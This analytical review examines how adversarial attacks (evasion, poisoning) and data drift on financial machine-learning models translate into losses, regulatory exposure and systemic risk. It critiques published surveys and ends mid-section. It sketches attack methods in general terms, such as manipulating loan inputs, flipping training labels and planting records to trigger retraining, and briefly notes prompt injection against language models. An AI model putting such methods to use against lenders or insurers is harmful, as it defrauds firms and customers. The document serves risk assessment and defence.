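# Linking attacks on financial machine learning models, and their failures, to losses, regulatory consequences and systemic risk

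## Financial models, how they fail, and who bears the consequences

A machine learning model is a program that finds a pattern in past records and applies it to new cases. Banks, lenders, payment firms and investment funds use these models to produce scores and forecasts for very large numbers of cases, then use the results to make decisions about money. The decisions go wrong when someone feeds the model misleading inputs or corrupts the records it learns from, or when conditions no longer match those records. The harm depends on which decisions change and whose money is at risk, and the model's error rate doesn't measure either.

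### Four uses of models in finance

In credit scoring, a lender enters an applicant's income, debts, repayment history and the sum requested, and the model returns a probability of default, meaning failure to repay. The lender uses this probability to approve or refuse the loan, and may also use it to set the interest rate. Fraud detection models give each payment or claim a risk score based on the amount, the time, the merchant, the device and the account's recent behaviour, and payments with high scores are held or blocked. Money-laundering detection models score longer histories of transfers, and a high score opens a case for an investigator.

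Trading models use recent prices and the order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell) to forecast where a price will go, and the trading system then sends an order. Related models price options, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset, and work out how to hedge them. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) lists the inputs to these models as historical market data and conventional pricing models, and the outputs as prices, hedging strategies and risk assessments. Company valuation models use the company's own accounts. Investors and regulators compute ratios from the annual report, which listed US companies file as a Form 10-K, and models turn the ratios into an estimate of earnings or a fraud-risk score. A person usually decides how to act on the result, such as an analyst who recommends the share, though a fund that screens companies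 by formula may buy based on the model's output alone.

Sources differ on how automatic the other actions are. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes chains in which a model's output triggers payment blocking, credit approval or portfolio rebalancing with little chance for a person to step in. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025), a summary of meetings between the European Central Bank and 13 banks, describes more human involvement. The banks said that their credit models support human decisions, except on small retail loans, which they sometimes automate, and that investigators follow up the real-time alerts from their fraud models. But the banks were reporting on themselves, and for some of them the "human in the loop" only explained a credit decision to a customer who asked. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach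 and colleagues, 2025), the supervisors' commentary on the workshops, also warns against generalising from so small a sample. Anyone assessing a failure has to establish how automated the firm's decisions are, because that determines how many bad decisions go out before somebody checks them.

### Evasion, poisoning and drift

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur. In an **evasion** attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model to get the output they want. For example, a loan applicant who learns that card balances weigh heavily in a lender's score could borrow from a relative to clear the cards for a week, and apply during that week. This would raise the score without improving the applicant's ability to repay. Only some inputs can be manipulated this way. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) treats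 self-reported income and repayment amounts as open to manipulation, and date of birth and account age as fixed.

Companies can do the same with their accounts. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025), Zeng and colleagues, working with two accountants and a lawyer, altered reported figures to raise earnings and lower fraud-risk scores. They report that about half of the attempts raised earnings by over 100% while reducing fraud-risk scores by 15%.

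**Poisoning** happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data or updates a model learns from, so that the trained model is wrong. An insurance employee working with a fraud ring might mark the ring's old claims as genuine, and the next model would then learn to pass similar claims. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds caught from 88% to 47%. For an attack on that scale to work, an insurer with 100,000 past claims would have to overlook 5,000 false labels. None of the banks that met the ECB lets a model keep learning once it is in use, so an attacker there would also have to wait until the next retraining for poisoned records to have any effect.

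**Drift** is a loss of accuracy that occurs without an attacker, because the world or the people being scored have changed since training. A lender whose records come from years of low interest rates will underestimate defaults when rates rise, because borrowers with the same income and debts default more often. Cohen and colleagues give an example from trading, an options model trained only on data from a calm market. Changes in the data do not always reduce performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed fraud records over successive periods in which the inputs shifted and the fraud rate moved between 4.32% and 3.13%, and found no significant drop in performance.

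An attack and an innocent failure can look alike because in both cases the firm sees only inputs, scores and, much later, outcomes. If defaults rise among approved borrowers, the economy may have turned, or a broker may have been coaching applicants. Monitoring the inputs may not help. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested monitors on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial changes added. The monitors caught every shift in the inputs but missed the cases in which the inputs kept their usual distribution and only their relation to fraud changed. No method that looks at inputs alone could have caught those cases. Fraudsters produce this pattern on purpose when they keep their payments looking ordinary, and a change in honest customers' habits can produce it by accident.

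Poisoning can also imitate drift. Many firms' defences against drift would follow the scheme described in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020). A detector tracks the model's errors, and when they rise, a new model trained on recent data replaces the old one. An attacker who plants false records can trigger that replacement, and the new model then learns from them. The detectors available in 2020 could not distinguish poisoning from real drift, so the paper introduces one designed to resist such records. Some of the literature also blurs the terms. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) classes attackers' adaptation to a deployed model as a special kind of drift, though "evasion" would make the cause clearer.

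### Five steps from the event to its wider effects

Whatever the cause, an assessment has to connect five things. In one example, a bank's fraud model gives low scores to small payments, and a gang finds this out.

1. **The event.** The gang splits its transfers into small amounts. The assessor needs to know when this began, how many payments it touched and what the gang was able to change.
2. **The model's errors.** The scores on these payments fall below what they should be. Counting the errors takes true outcomes, which arrive only when customers complain, days or weeks afterwards.
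3. **The changed decisions.** The bank releases payments that it would otherwise have held. A score that falls without crossing the bank's cut-off changes nothing, and an investigator may still stop some of the rest.
4. **The firm's losses and legal exposure.** The bank refunds victims and recovers what it can. Separately, a regulator may ask whether its controls met the law, and the answer need not depend on the size of the loss.
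5. **The effects on other firms.** The money passes through accounts elsewhere, and other banks that bought the same model have the same gap. Often there will be nothing to report at this step.

The fourth step is hard even for the firm itself. Singh and colleagues note that banks struggle to quantify the benefits of their AI models, and estimating the financial cost of a failure requires much the same records.

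### The measures, and why accuracy is a poor guide to cost

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would default. It refuses the 200 with the highest risk scores, and the score at which it starts refusing is its **decision threshold**. The refused group contains 60 of the would-be defaulters and 140 sound borrowers. The 40 approved defaulters are **false negatives**, bad cases that the model passes, and they make up 40% of all defaulters. The 140 refused sound borrowers are **false positives**, good cases that the model flags, and they make up about 16% of all sound borrowers.

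**AUC** (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks cases, regardless of the threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher risk score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0.75 means 75 pairs out of 100 are in the right order. If the imaginary model gives every defaulter a higher risk score than every sound borrower within each group, approved and refused, the only pairs in the wrong order are the 40 approved defaulters set against the 140 refused sound borrowers. These are 5,600 of 90,000 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.94.

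If a fault shuffles the scores at random within each group, AUC falls from 0.94 to 0.72, but the lender still approves the same 800 people, so the fault causes no loss. A much smaller drop in AUC can be expensive. If there is no fault, but a refused applicant who would default on a €2 million loan manipulates the application and gets the lowest risk score of all, AUC falls only to 0.93. Everyone else applied for €10,000, and the lender loses €1.2 million on this one loan if it recovers 40% of the money. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, a model's materiality similarly depends on its exposure (the size of the portfolio, for instance) and its purpose.

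The shuffle costs this lender nothing only because it uses the score just to approve or reject loans. A lender that also sets interest rates from the score needs **calibration**, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Among 1,000 loans scored at 10%, for example, about 100 should default. A model can still rank borrowers equally well after its calibration has worsened. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 2013 loans from the online lender LendingClub and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate in the data rose from 15.6% to 23.3% between those years. The best model's AUC barely changed (0.652 on 2013 loans, 0.659 on 2016 loans), but its predicted default rates on the 2016 loans differed from the observed rates by 7 to 8 percentage points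 on average. A uniform shift of the scores removed most of that gap, but it relied on outcomes that no lender would have had at the time. The dataset contains only loans whose outcome was settled, so the rise in defaults may reflect worse borrowers, how the dataset was assembled, or both.

Calibration matters for the threshold too. Let approving a defaulter cost $c_{FN}$ and refusing a sound borrower cost $c_{FP}$. At a default probability $p$, approval costs $p \cdot c_{FN}$ on average and refusal costs $(1-p) \cdot c_{FP}$, so the lender should refuse once

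$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

If a defaulter costs the lender €6,000 and a lost customer costs €600, the lender breaks even on applicants with a default probability of about 9%. The formula in Baviskar's paper on defences swaps the two costs, so a lender using it would approve applicants with a default probability of up to 91%.

**Expected loss** on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the exposure lost on default, times the amount exposed. At 5%, 60% and €10,000, it comes to €300. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) uses the model's own predicted probability, which gives a *model-implied loss*. The *realised loss* is what the lender counts once it knows who repaid. If the true probability in the example is 30% and the applicant has faked a 5%, the model-implied loss is still €300 while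 loans like this one lose €1,800 on average, so successful evasion makes the loan book look safer. This is a reason for care with a result in the same author's paper on defences, where an attack cut AUC from 0.735 to 0.658 and raised expected loss by about 5%. The attack changed only the inputs, so the rise can only have come through the model's predictions.

Averages also hide the bad years, so risk managers use two further measures for those. The Basel Committee, the international body that sets bank capital standards, defines both for trading portfolios in *Market risk terminology*. **Value-at-risk** is the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a given period. **Expected shortfall** is the average loss in the cases that exceed value-at-risk. Suppose next year has 100 equally likely outcomes, in which the five worst losses are €10, €12, €15, €20 and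 €43 million and the sixth worst is €9 million. The 95% value-at-risk is €9 million and the expected shortfall is €20 million. An attack that doubled the worst loss would not change value-at-risk.

### Who bears the cost

In lending, wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one harm different people. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses the unpaid money, unless it has sold the loan, in which case the investors who bought it do. When a lender refuses a sound applicant (a false positive), it forgoes some interest, but the applicant may lose a house purchase or the working capital for a business. A lender's accounts will therefore understate the harm from false positives. Poor calibration harms borrowers less visibly, through wrong interest rates, and aggregate accuracy figures may not reveal it (Shoeibi et al.).

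Refund rules and contracts divide losses from payment fraud among the bank, the customer and the merchant, so the same missed payment can be the bank's loss in one country and the customer's in another. False alarms block customers' legitimate payments and take up the bank's investigators' time. By contrast, a bank that misses a laundered transfer loses nothing that day and may even earn a fee. The crime that the money supports harms the public, and the bank pays only if an authority later penalises it. An estimate based on the bank's own losses would therefore put the cost of a detection model made to miss laundering at close to zero.

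Trading losses fall on whoever supplied the capital, such as a fund's investors or a bank's shareholders. Much of the loss is a transfer to the trader on the other side, who may be the attacker. Outsiders lose money when forced sales push down the prices of assets they hold, or when the firm can no longer pay its debts. When a model overvalues a company, investors who buy at the inflated price and creditors who lend based on its accounts lose money, while shareholders who sell before the price falls gain. The fund manager who ran the deceived model may lose little beyond fees, because the money belonged to clients.

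## What published reviews say about consequences

Although literature reviews gather dozens of experiments, no review in the table below follows a specific attack through all five steps to its consequences. Most describe the event and the model's errors in some detail but mention the later steps only briefly or omit them.

*When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey by Zeng and colleagues, comes closest. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on records laid out in rows and columns, such as a lender's loan files. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) focuses on payment cards. *Adversarial machine learning* (Pelekis, Koutroubas and colleagues, 2025) and *A meta-survey of adversarial attacks against artificial intelligence algorithms, including diffusion models*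 (Pawlicki, Pawlicka and colleagues, 2025) cover attacks on AI in general. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence for Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) is mainly about AI as a defence against fraudsters. The last row represents the official reviews of AI and financial stability that central banks and bodies such as the Financial Stability Board publish. "Words" means that the writers discuss a step without measuring it.

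| Review | 1. Event | 2. Model's errors | 3. Changed decisions | 4. Losses and legal exposure | 5. Other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Numbers | Numbers | Words | Numbers for some simulated trading, otherwise words | Words |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Words | Words | Words, briefly | One study cited | None |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Words | Words | Words | Words | Words, briefly |
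| Pelekis and colleagues; Pawlicki and colleagues | General | General | Finance outside stated scope | Finance outside stated scope | Finance outside stated scope |
| *A Review of Artificial Intelligence for Financial Fraud Detection* | Mostly fraud schemes | Detection performance | Words | A total for all fraud | Not among its research questions |
| Official stability reviews | Rarely specific | Rarely specific | Words | Words | Words |

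### Risk ratings in place of estimates

Zeng and colleagues divide the life of a financial model into three stages and sort attacks into seventeen types. In the training and updating stage, three types corrupt the training data and three corrupt the updates in federated learning, where several banks train one shared model by exchanging parameter changes instead of customer records. Four types alter the inputs to a deployed model. The other seven fall under operation and monitoring. Four of these are forms of prompt injection, in which planted text takes over a language model's instructions, and three are forms of deepfake that defeat identity checks. All seventeen types require an attacker and none covers drift, so the scheme is of limited use to a firm that doesn't yet know whether its bad loans come from fraud or from the economy.

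The reviewers recorded the financial task under attack and the "downstream operational consequence" for every paper they kept. These records are the closest these reviews come to linking the first step to the fourth. The published entries are short phrases, grouped by attack type. The entry for hidden triggers in a shared credit model lists the approval of high-risk loans and a "safe passage" for laundered money, both of which are changed decisions. The entry for attacks that distort all of the shared model's parameters lists a model reduced to random guessing, which is only an error rate. The entries can't be added up because they give no amounts and stop at different steps.

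The comparison tables rate thirteen of the seventeen types: four as medium, one as medium-high, four as high and four as very high. For the poisoning attacks, the tables label the rating "systemic risk priority". The reviewers don't define the scale or base any rating on a probability or a sum of money. Their reasons concern the attack itself rather than how much money depends on the affected decisions. For example, they rate planting malicious records in the training data "very high" because it takes few records, adds almost no computation when the model runs, and can bias a model through repeated retraining. Those properties make an attack easy to carry out and hard to spot.

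The ratings also fit poorly with the evidence in the same survey, because ranking the attacks by measured financial damage would give a different order. The four experiments behind the "very high" rating used general image collections, photographs of faces, artificial two-dimensional points and records of cloud-service use, so the reviewers are inferring that the attacks would work on credit-default models. They rate label flipping as only medium, though in one experiment trading losses rose by more than 130% after the attacker flipped 10% of the labels, and another experiment used insurance claims. The four unrated types are the ones that alter a deployed model's inputs, and a simulated trading strategy lost about $200,000 under such an attack.

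Specialists in card fraud might dispute the order too. Lunghi and colleagues set poisoning aside because fraudsters generally can't reach a payment system's training data and would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter among the huge number processed each day. But they note that a system that retrains on its most recent data gives new transactions more weight. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a survey of defences that rely on system design, orders attack types by the nature of the risk to a business and lists poisoning first. Each view may be right for a different firm, since a bank that trains a model jointly with competitors is more at risk from poisoning than a card processor that trains alone. Nobody can settle which attack deserves the money for defences without knowing the firm, the number of attempts and the sum at stake.

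Lunghi and colleagues point out that a firm that rates the threat too low stays open to the next effective attack, while one that rates it too high may adopt a more robust but less accurate model. Every day, the less accurate model raises more false alarms and misses ordinary frauds that the old model would have caught, even though the attack it guards against may never come.

Zeng and colleagues use events like the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, to illustrate how the effects of altered inputs might escalate beyond the firm. US regulators traced that crash mainly to a large automated sell order in a nervous market. The crash is good evidence that automated trading can spread trouble, but not that an attack on a learned model has done so.

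### How the earlier surveys divide the subject

Zeng and colleagues compare their work with six earlier surveys, which they sort into four groups. The first group is about cybersecurity in digital finance. Javaheri and colleagues cover threats to whole platforms, while Asmar and Tuqan treat machine learning mainly as a tool for catching intruders. In the second group, Vuković and colleagues cover the adoption and regulation of AI in financial services, with security as one topic among many. In the third, Yeo and colleagues review explainable AI, meaning methods for showing why a model gave its answer, but a model that is easy to explain can still be easy to fool. The fourth group consists of general reviews by Pelekis and by Pawlicki.

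The general reviews are criticized for missing what matters in finance: errors with unequal costs, audit and compliance duties, losses that spread through markets and portfolios, and models at different firms that fail together. The list is good, but the new survey doesn't measure most of it either. Its tables put no cost on a missed fraud or a false alarm, and give no estimate of how many firms would fail at once. In its introduction, the survey places broader economic, regulatory and policy analysis outside its scope, but in its comparison with earlier work, it promises to connect technical failures to business, regulatory and systemic outcomes. The two statements are compatible only if "connect" means naming a possible outcome.

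Pelekis and colleagues examine four industries: cars, digital healthcare, electric power and language-model systems. Pawlicki and colleagues review other systematic reviews, an approach called an umbrella review, to assess attack strategies, the effectiveness of defences and gaps in research. They find that threats first studied in image recognition have spread to language models, federated learning and models of networks. An umbrella review can report losses only if the reviews it covers recorded them. Al-Hussaeni, Fung and colleagues treat adversarial machine learning as a barrier to using AI in safety-critical environments, where the harm is of a different kind from a bad loan.

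### What an attack's success rate leaves out

Dyrmishi and colleagues give the clearest account of what researchers measure instead of money. They found 53 papers that introduce a total of 61 new attacks on tabular models, and checked each paper against eight practical criteria, which do not include cost or harm. All 53 papers address efficacy, which researchers usually express as the attack success rate, the share of altered cases that the model gets wrong.

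The distance between a success rate and a loss is easy to write down. Suppose a lender faces $N$ altered applications. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the alteration turns a refusal into an approval, $b_i$ be 1 if that applicant then defaults, and $L_i$ be the money lost on the default. Then

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i, \qquad \text{loss from defaults} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, b_i\, L_i.$$

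An experiment with a fixed test set can measure the first quantity. Measuring the second also requires the true outcomes, the amounts, and a realistic $N$. The experiment's own $N$ may not be realistic because the researcher chooses how many cases to alter, and not all of a real lender's applicants cheat.

This calculation needs several of the neglected criteria. One is whether an altered case keeps its true label, which only 6 of the 53 papers consider. Suppose an attack raises an applicant's income until the model approves the loan. If the applicant lied, the approval may well be a mistake. If the applicant really took a second job, the altered record describes a better borrower, and the approval was correct. Kireev and colleagues, whose paper is among the 53, argue that the threat is real whenever the attacker can feasibly achieve their goal, regardless of whether the true label changes.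 That is a reasonable position in security, but in a loss estimate the true label determines whether $b_i$ is 0 or 1.

Eleven papers consider whether altered records look plausible. More papers (44) ensure that altered records are feasible, for example by keeping ages within range, but a feasible record can still look suspicious. This matters for the third step, because an investigator or an automatic check may stop an application that the model has passed if the stated income doesn't fit the stated job.

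Only 15 papers test transferability, the share of successful attacks on one model that also fool another. This is the closest thing in the technical literature to a measurement of the fifth step, since it bears on whether an attack that works at one bank would work at another. Zeng and colleagues report a case in which altered card transactions transferred from one kind of model to another with 94% effectiveness, but both models were trained on the same data. Two banks with different customers and records could have much less in common, so a transfer rate from a shared dataset is probably at the high end of what to expect between them.

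In the paper on macroeconomic stress, Baviskar also observes that most studies of financial models test robustness under a single, unchanging set of economic conditions, which in effect assumes that a model is as easy to fool in a recession as in a boom. Robustness matters most to a lender in a recession, when more of the wrongly approved borrowers default and the lender recovers less from each.

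Dyrmishi and colleagues name one exception to the reliance on error rates, a 2020 study of attacks on a credit-scoring system in which Ghamizi and colleagues measured success by the money the bank lost. The attacks searched for altered applications that would fool the model, differ as little as possible from the originals, obey the data's constraints and increase the attacker's gain from the overdraft. The reviewers write that such assessments remain uncommon. Ghamizi and Cordy co-authored both the study and the review, which may be why the reviewers noticed the gap.

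### Fraud totals and fraud detection scores

Reviews of fraud detection mention money, usually in the opening paragraphs. Lunghi and colleagues cite global losses from payment fraud of $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence for Financial Fraud Detection* cites losses of over $400 billion in the United States alone. That is more than twelve times the 2020 global figure, so the two reviews must be using very different definitions of fraud. Neither review's figures measure the cost of adversarial attacks on models. Most of the money could have gone to fraudsters who never thought about a model, and the totals don't separate out payments that a detector missed because someone had deceived it.

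These reviews help explain why errors are hard to count. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence for Financial Fraud Detection* draws on studies from 2015 to 2025 and treats drift and late labels as central problems, which many writers on attacks do not. The labels also depend on which alerts investigators had time to examine, so a model trained on them may learn the bank's investigation habits rather than fraud itself. This matters especially for evasion, because a fraud that receives a low score isn't investigated, and if the victim doesn't complain either, it stays in the records as a genuine payment.

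The same review warns that researchers often rebalance their data by adding frauds or dropping genuine payments, and that the results may not carry over to a working system. For example, if a detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments, about 99% of its alerts are correct on a test set that is half fraud. Among a million payments of which 0.2% are fraudulent, the same detector raises 1,800 correct alerts and 9,980 false ones, so only about 15% are correct. A bank that budgeted for investigators using the test-set figure would have far too few.

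Fewer studies of fraud detection consider the attacker. In a guide to attacks on card-fraud detection, Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) write that researchers have largely ignored the subject despite its economic relevance. Their guide starts from the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The 2023 paper shows why the threat model matters for cost. Each stolen card costs the fraudster money. An investigator may block a card even after a payment has gone through, so the fraudster learns slowly and from unreliable signals. The fraudster also can't see some of the model's inputs, such as the recent number of frauds at a shop's terminal. The paper leaves open how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. Knowing that would help greatly in estimating losses, because it would give the number of attempts and the attacker's costs.

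In a thesis on the same subject, Lunghi tested several common attacks and found that they work poorly against fraud detection because their designers had a different kind of attacker in mind. Success rates from other fields may therefore overstate the danger to a card issuer. Lunghi also presents what the thesis describes as the first quantitative model of fraudsters in the fraud-detection literature, with experiments on real industrial data.

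### Official reviews work from the other end

Reviews of AI and financial stability start from the fifth step. They examine what happens when many firms rely on the same supplier, or when the firms' models react to the same news in the same way. They rarely specify which inputs an attacker could alter, by how much, and how far the scores would then move.

Technical reviews therefore don't give stability analysts the figures they need. To work out whether trouble would spread, an analyst needs the size of the loss, the number of institutions that suffer it and the time over which it arrives. A technical review reports the share of test cases on which one model failed. Converting that share into those figures requires decision thresholds, exposures, recovery rates and refund rules, which belong to the third and fourth steps. No review in the table has numbers for the third step.

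### Why the gap persists

Secrecy is the usual explanation for the lack of published data. Lunghi and colleagues call the lack of shared results a significant challenge for fraud detection research and attribute it to confidentiality. One of the four is employed by Worldline, a payment company, but their paper contains no loss figure from the company. Zeng and colleagues also list proprietary data among the limits of their survey.

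Secrecy explains why there are few figures for losses from real attacks, but not why there are few for simulated ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues catalogue 61 datasets, of which five appear in more than four studies. Two of those five, LendingClub's loans and a public collection of card transactions from a fraud-detection contest, record amounts of money. Yet only 5 of the 53 papers set out to study finance, and some of the others evidently use the loans as convenient tabular data. Papers that use the loans could, with little extra work, add up the amounts of those wrongly approved.

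Baviskar's paper on defences shows that financial losses can be estimated, reporting expected loss, value-at-risk and expected shortfall alongside the usual measures of ranking and calibration. A risk manager could use these figures as a starting point but would need to correct them, because they are calculated from the model's own probabilities and assume an attacker who knows the model completely. They also assume that the attacker may push a score across the threshold in either direction, although applicants have no reason to seek a refusal.

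The separation between disciplines explains more of the gap than secrecy does. The 53 papers appeared in 46 venues, none of them a finance or economics journal. The closest were a conference on AI in finance and a workshop on financial modelling. Reviewers at security and machine learning conferences expect a new attack to have a higher success rate than earlier ones, and Dyrmishi and colleagues suspect that a competitive success rate has become a requirement for publication. Nobody in that process asks what a default costs, and few of the supervisors and economists who do ask build attacks.

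The absence of economic work from these reviews is partly a result of how the reviewers searched for and selected papers, so it does not prove that no such work exists. Zeng and colleagues exclude purely economic, legal or policy discussions that have no material connection to a weakness in learning or inference. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched for "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example" together with "tabular data", terms that an economist writing about borrowers who game a scorecard would be unlikely to use. They also kept only papers that introduce a new attack, which would rule out a study that ran a well-known attack on a credit model to estimate the financial damage. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence for Financial Fraud Detection* admits studies that apply AI to detecting fraud and report an evaluation, so a study of what fraud costs a bank would fall outside it unless it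 also tested a detector.

### How far a technical survey should go

A technical reviewer can reply that this asks for too much. The loss from an attack depends on the firm's loan sizes, threshold and refund obligations, and on how quickly its staff notice. A figure in euros would describe a particular bank but appear to describe the field, and readers would quote it for years. It may be wiser for a survey to establish which attacks work, and under which constraints, and leave estimating losses to people who can see the accounts.

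The reply is sound as a division of labour, and it justifies much of what these surveys leave out. But it requires technical researchers to report results that others can use to estimate losses. A success rate alone isn't enough for that, but a record of which cases crossed a stated threshold, in which direction, for what amounts and after how many attempts could be, and producing it requires no confidential data. The reply also doesn't justify ratings of systemic risk. A reviewer who examines only the model hasn't seen the exposures or the links between firms, and so has no basis for calling one attack a "very high" systemic priority and another a "medium" one.

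## Defining the attack or failure to be assessed

Estimating the cost of an attack or failure requires a description specific enough to determine how many decisions could change and for how long. A threat model supplies part of that description, but a financial firm also needs to know what each attempt costs the attacker, how many attempts are possible, which of the firm's decisions would change, and how soon somebody would notice. Drift can be described in the same way, with a change in the world in place of the attacker.

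| Field | Attack | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Who acts, and what they gain | What changed in the world, and when |
| Inputs | Which inputs they can change, and at what cost | Which inputs moved, or stopped predicting the outcome |
| Knowledge | What they know of the model | Not applicable |
| Frequency | How often they can try | How many customers the change reaches, and how fast |
| Decision | Which decision changes, in the attacker's favour | Which decisions change, possibly in both directions |
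| Discovery | Who notices, and when | Who notices, and when |

The attacker's goal determines which errors to count. A borrower who overstates income wants a loan, so the assessor counts only refusals that became approvals. Someone who wants to disrupt a payment firm would instead try to get genuine payments blocked, which Lunghi and colleagues class as an attack on availability.

The gain also affects what the lender can recover. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* says a wrongly approved loan may cost orders of magnitude more when the borrower is an attacker, who can move the money out of reach. For one unsecured loan with a 10% probability of default and a 60% loss on default, an ordinary approval costs an average of 6% of the sum lent. An attacker who repays nothing costs 100%, about 17 times as much, which is a smaller gap than the paper suggests.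 Only larger or repeated loans can raise the damage further, so the number of attempts needs its own field.

A drift scenario has no attacker. Suppose the largest employer in a town closes. People who work for its suppliers still state their incomes truthfully, but those incomes no longer predict repayment as well, because the jobs are at risk. Stricter document checks that would stop a lying applicant would not prevent this failure. To define the scenario, the assessor needs the date of the closure, the share of applicants it affects, and the number of loans the lender will approve before it adjusts the model.

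### What an attacker can change, and at what price

How easily an applicant can misstate income depends on what the lender checks. If the lender compares stated income with payroll or tax records, income is nearly as hard to falsify as the age of an account. The same model is therefore easier to manipulate at a lender that checks less, and a robustness test that leaves out the lender's checks measures only part of the risk.

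Company accounts also have arithmetical limits. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, so a company that invents €1 million of profit adds €1 million to equity (ignoring tax) and must show more assets or fewer liabilities to match. An auditor can then ask for evidence of any extra asset. An experiment that raises profit and changes nothing else produces accounts that don't balance, which the simplest check would reject. Zeng and colleagues list such accounting rules, plausibility and a limited budget for changes among the constraints that general research on attacks leaves out. In trading, an attacker is limited by having to place real orders or get forged news into circulation.

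Payment histories are hard to fake for a different reason. Fraud models use features built from many transactions, such as a customer's usual spending, so the same payment can look normal on one card and suspicious on another. Even if attackers knew which feature values would pass, they would still have to find payments that produce those values when combined with the card's earlier transactions. Lunghi and colleagues write that such payments are extremely hard to find and sometimes don't exist. A lender that scores months of account activity gets similar protection, because a false history takes months to build and ties up money.

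A rational attacker weighs these costs against the expected gain. If $q$ is the chance of success, $G$ the gain and $C$ the cost of one attempt, including labour and the risk of arrest, the attacker tries only when $qG > C$. A lender can therefore make an attack unprofitable by raising $C$, even if its model is as easy to fool as before.

### The laboratory attacker and the loan applicant

Many experiments give the attacker full ("white-box") access to the model. The attacker can then compute its gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a tiny change in each input, and can easily test thousands of variants. A loan applicant, by contrast, sees only a form and, later, an approval or refusal, and each attempt leaves a record under the applicant's name.

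The number of inputs an attacker can change matters as much as what the attacker knows. For example, a lender might refuse applicants above a default probability of 9%, and its model might score an applicant at 15%. Many credit models add up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds are −1.73 at 15% and −2.31 at 9%, so the applicant has to lower the total by 0.58 to be accepted. If each extra €1,000 of monthly income lowers it by 0.3, the applicant has to add about €1,900. Someone who earns €2,000 would have to claim nearly twice that, and a payslip would disprove it. An attacker in a laboratory test who may adjust ten inputs has to lower the total by only 0.058 with each, so no single change need stand out.

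Some research does restrict the attacker. Lunghi and colleagues describe a bank fraud study in which Carminati and colleagues tested attackers with full, partial and minimal knowledge. In that study, they found only two features that a fraudster can freely change, the time and the amount of a payment.

In *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers, Fatima calls the assumption of complete access unrealistic for commercial models. An employee who helped build the model might have nearly complete access, though, and full-access tests also set an upper limit on what applicants could achieve. If a thorough search with full access can't get an applicant approved by changing income alone, an applicant who knows nothing about the model won't manage it either. An assessor who enters this upper limit as the expected success rate will overstate the loss.

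### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that anyone outside research attacks models the way researchers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) or from gradient computations.

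They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the model gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to sort by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. This is good evidence that crude methods work against a modern model. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses refined ones, because a well-optimised attack would make the model classify a page as harmless with high confidence, and the page would not have been among the uncertain samples. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

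*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection, but it relies on Apruzzese's work and reports no new search for cases.

The researchers also examined how academics measure an attack's cost. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with adversarial machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in dollars, which covered only expenses, and none measured human effort. Papers usually count queries instead, meaning inputs submitted to the model to see how it responds. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A query count would rank the slower team's attack as less costly because it leaves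 out the value of the team's time. Against a lender, 320 queries could mean 320 loan applications, which the lender would probably notice.

Real models are also used alongside other controls. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past several layers of checks, some of which don't use machine learning. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, observe that researchers often study models in isolation, although firms use them inside larger systems. A loan application may have to pass an identity check, fixed lending rules, a credit model and sometimes a review by a member of staff. Fooling one of these checks may not produce a loan, so the scenario should name the decision that changes.

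### The public record of attacks on identity checks

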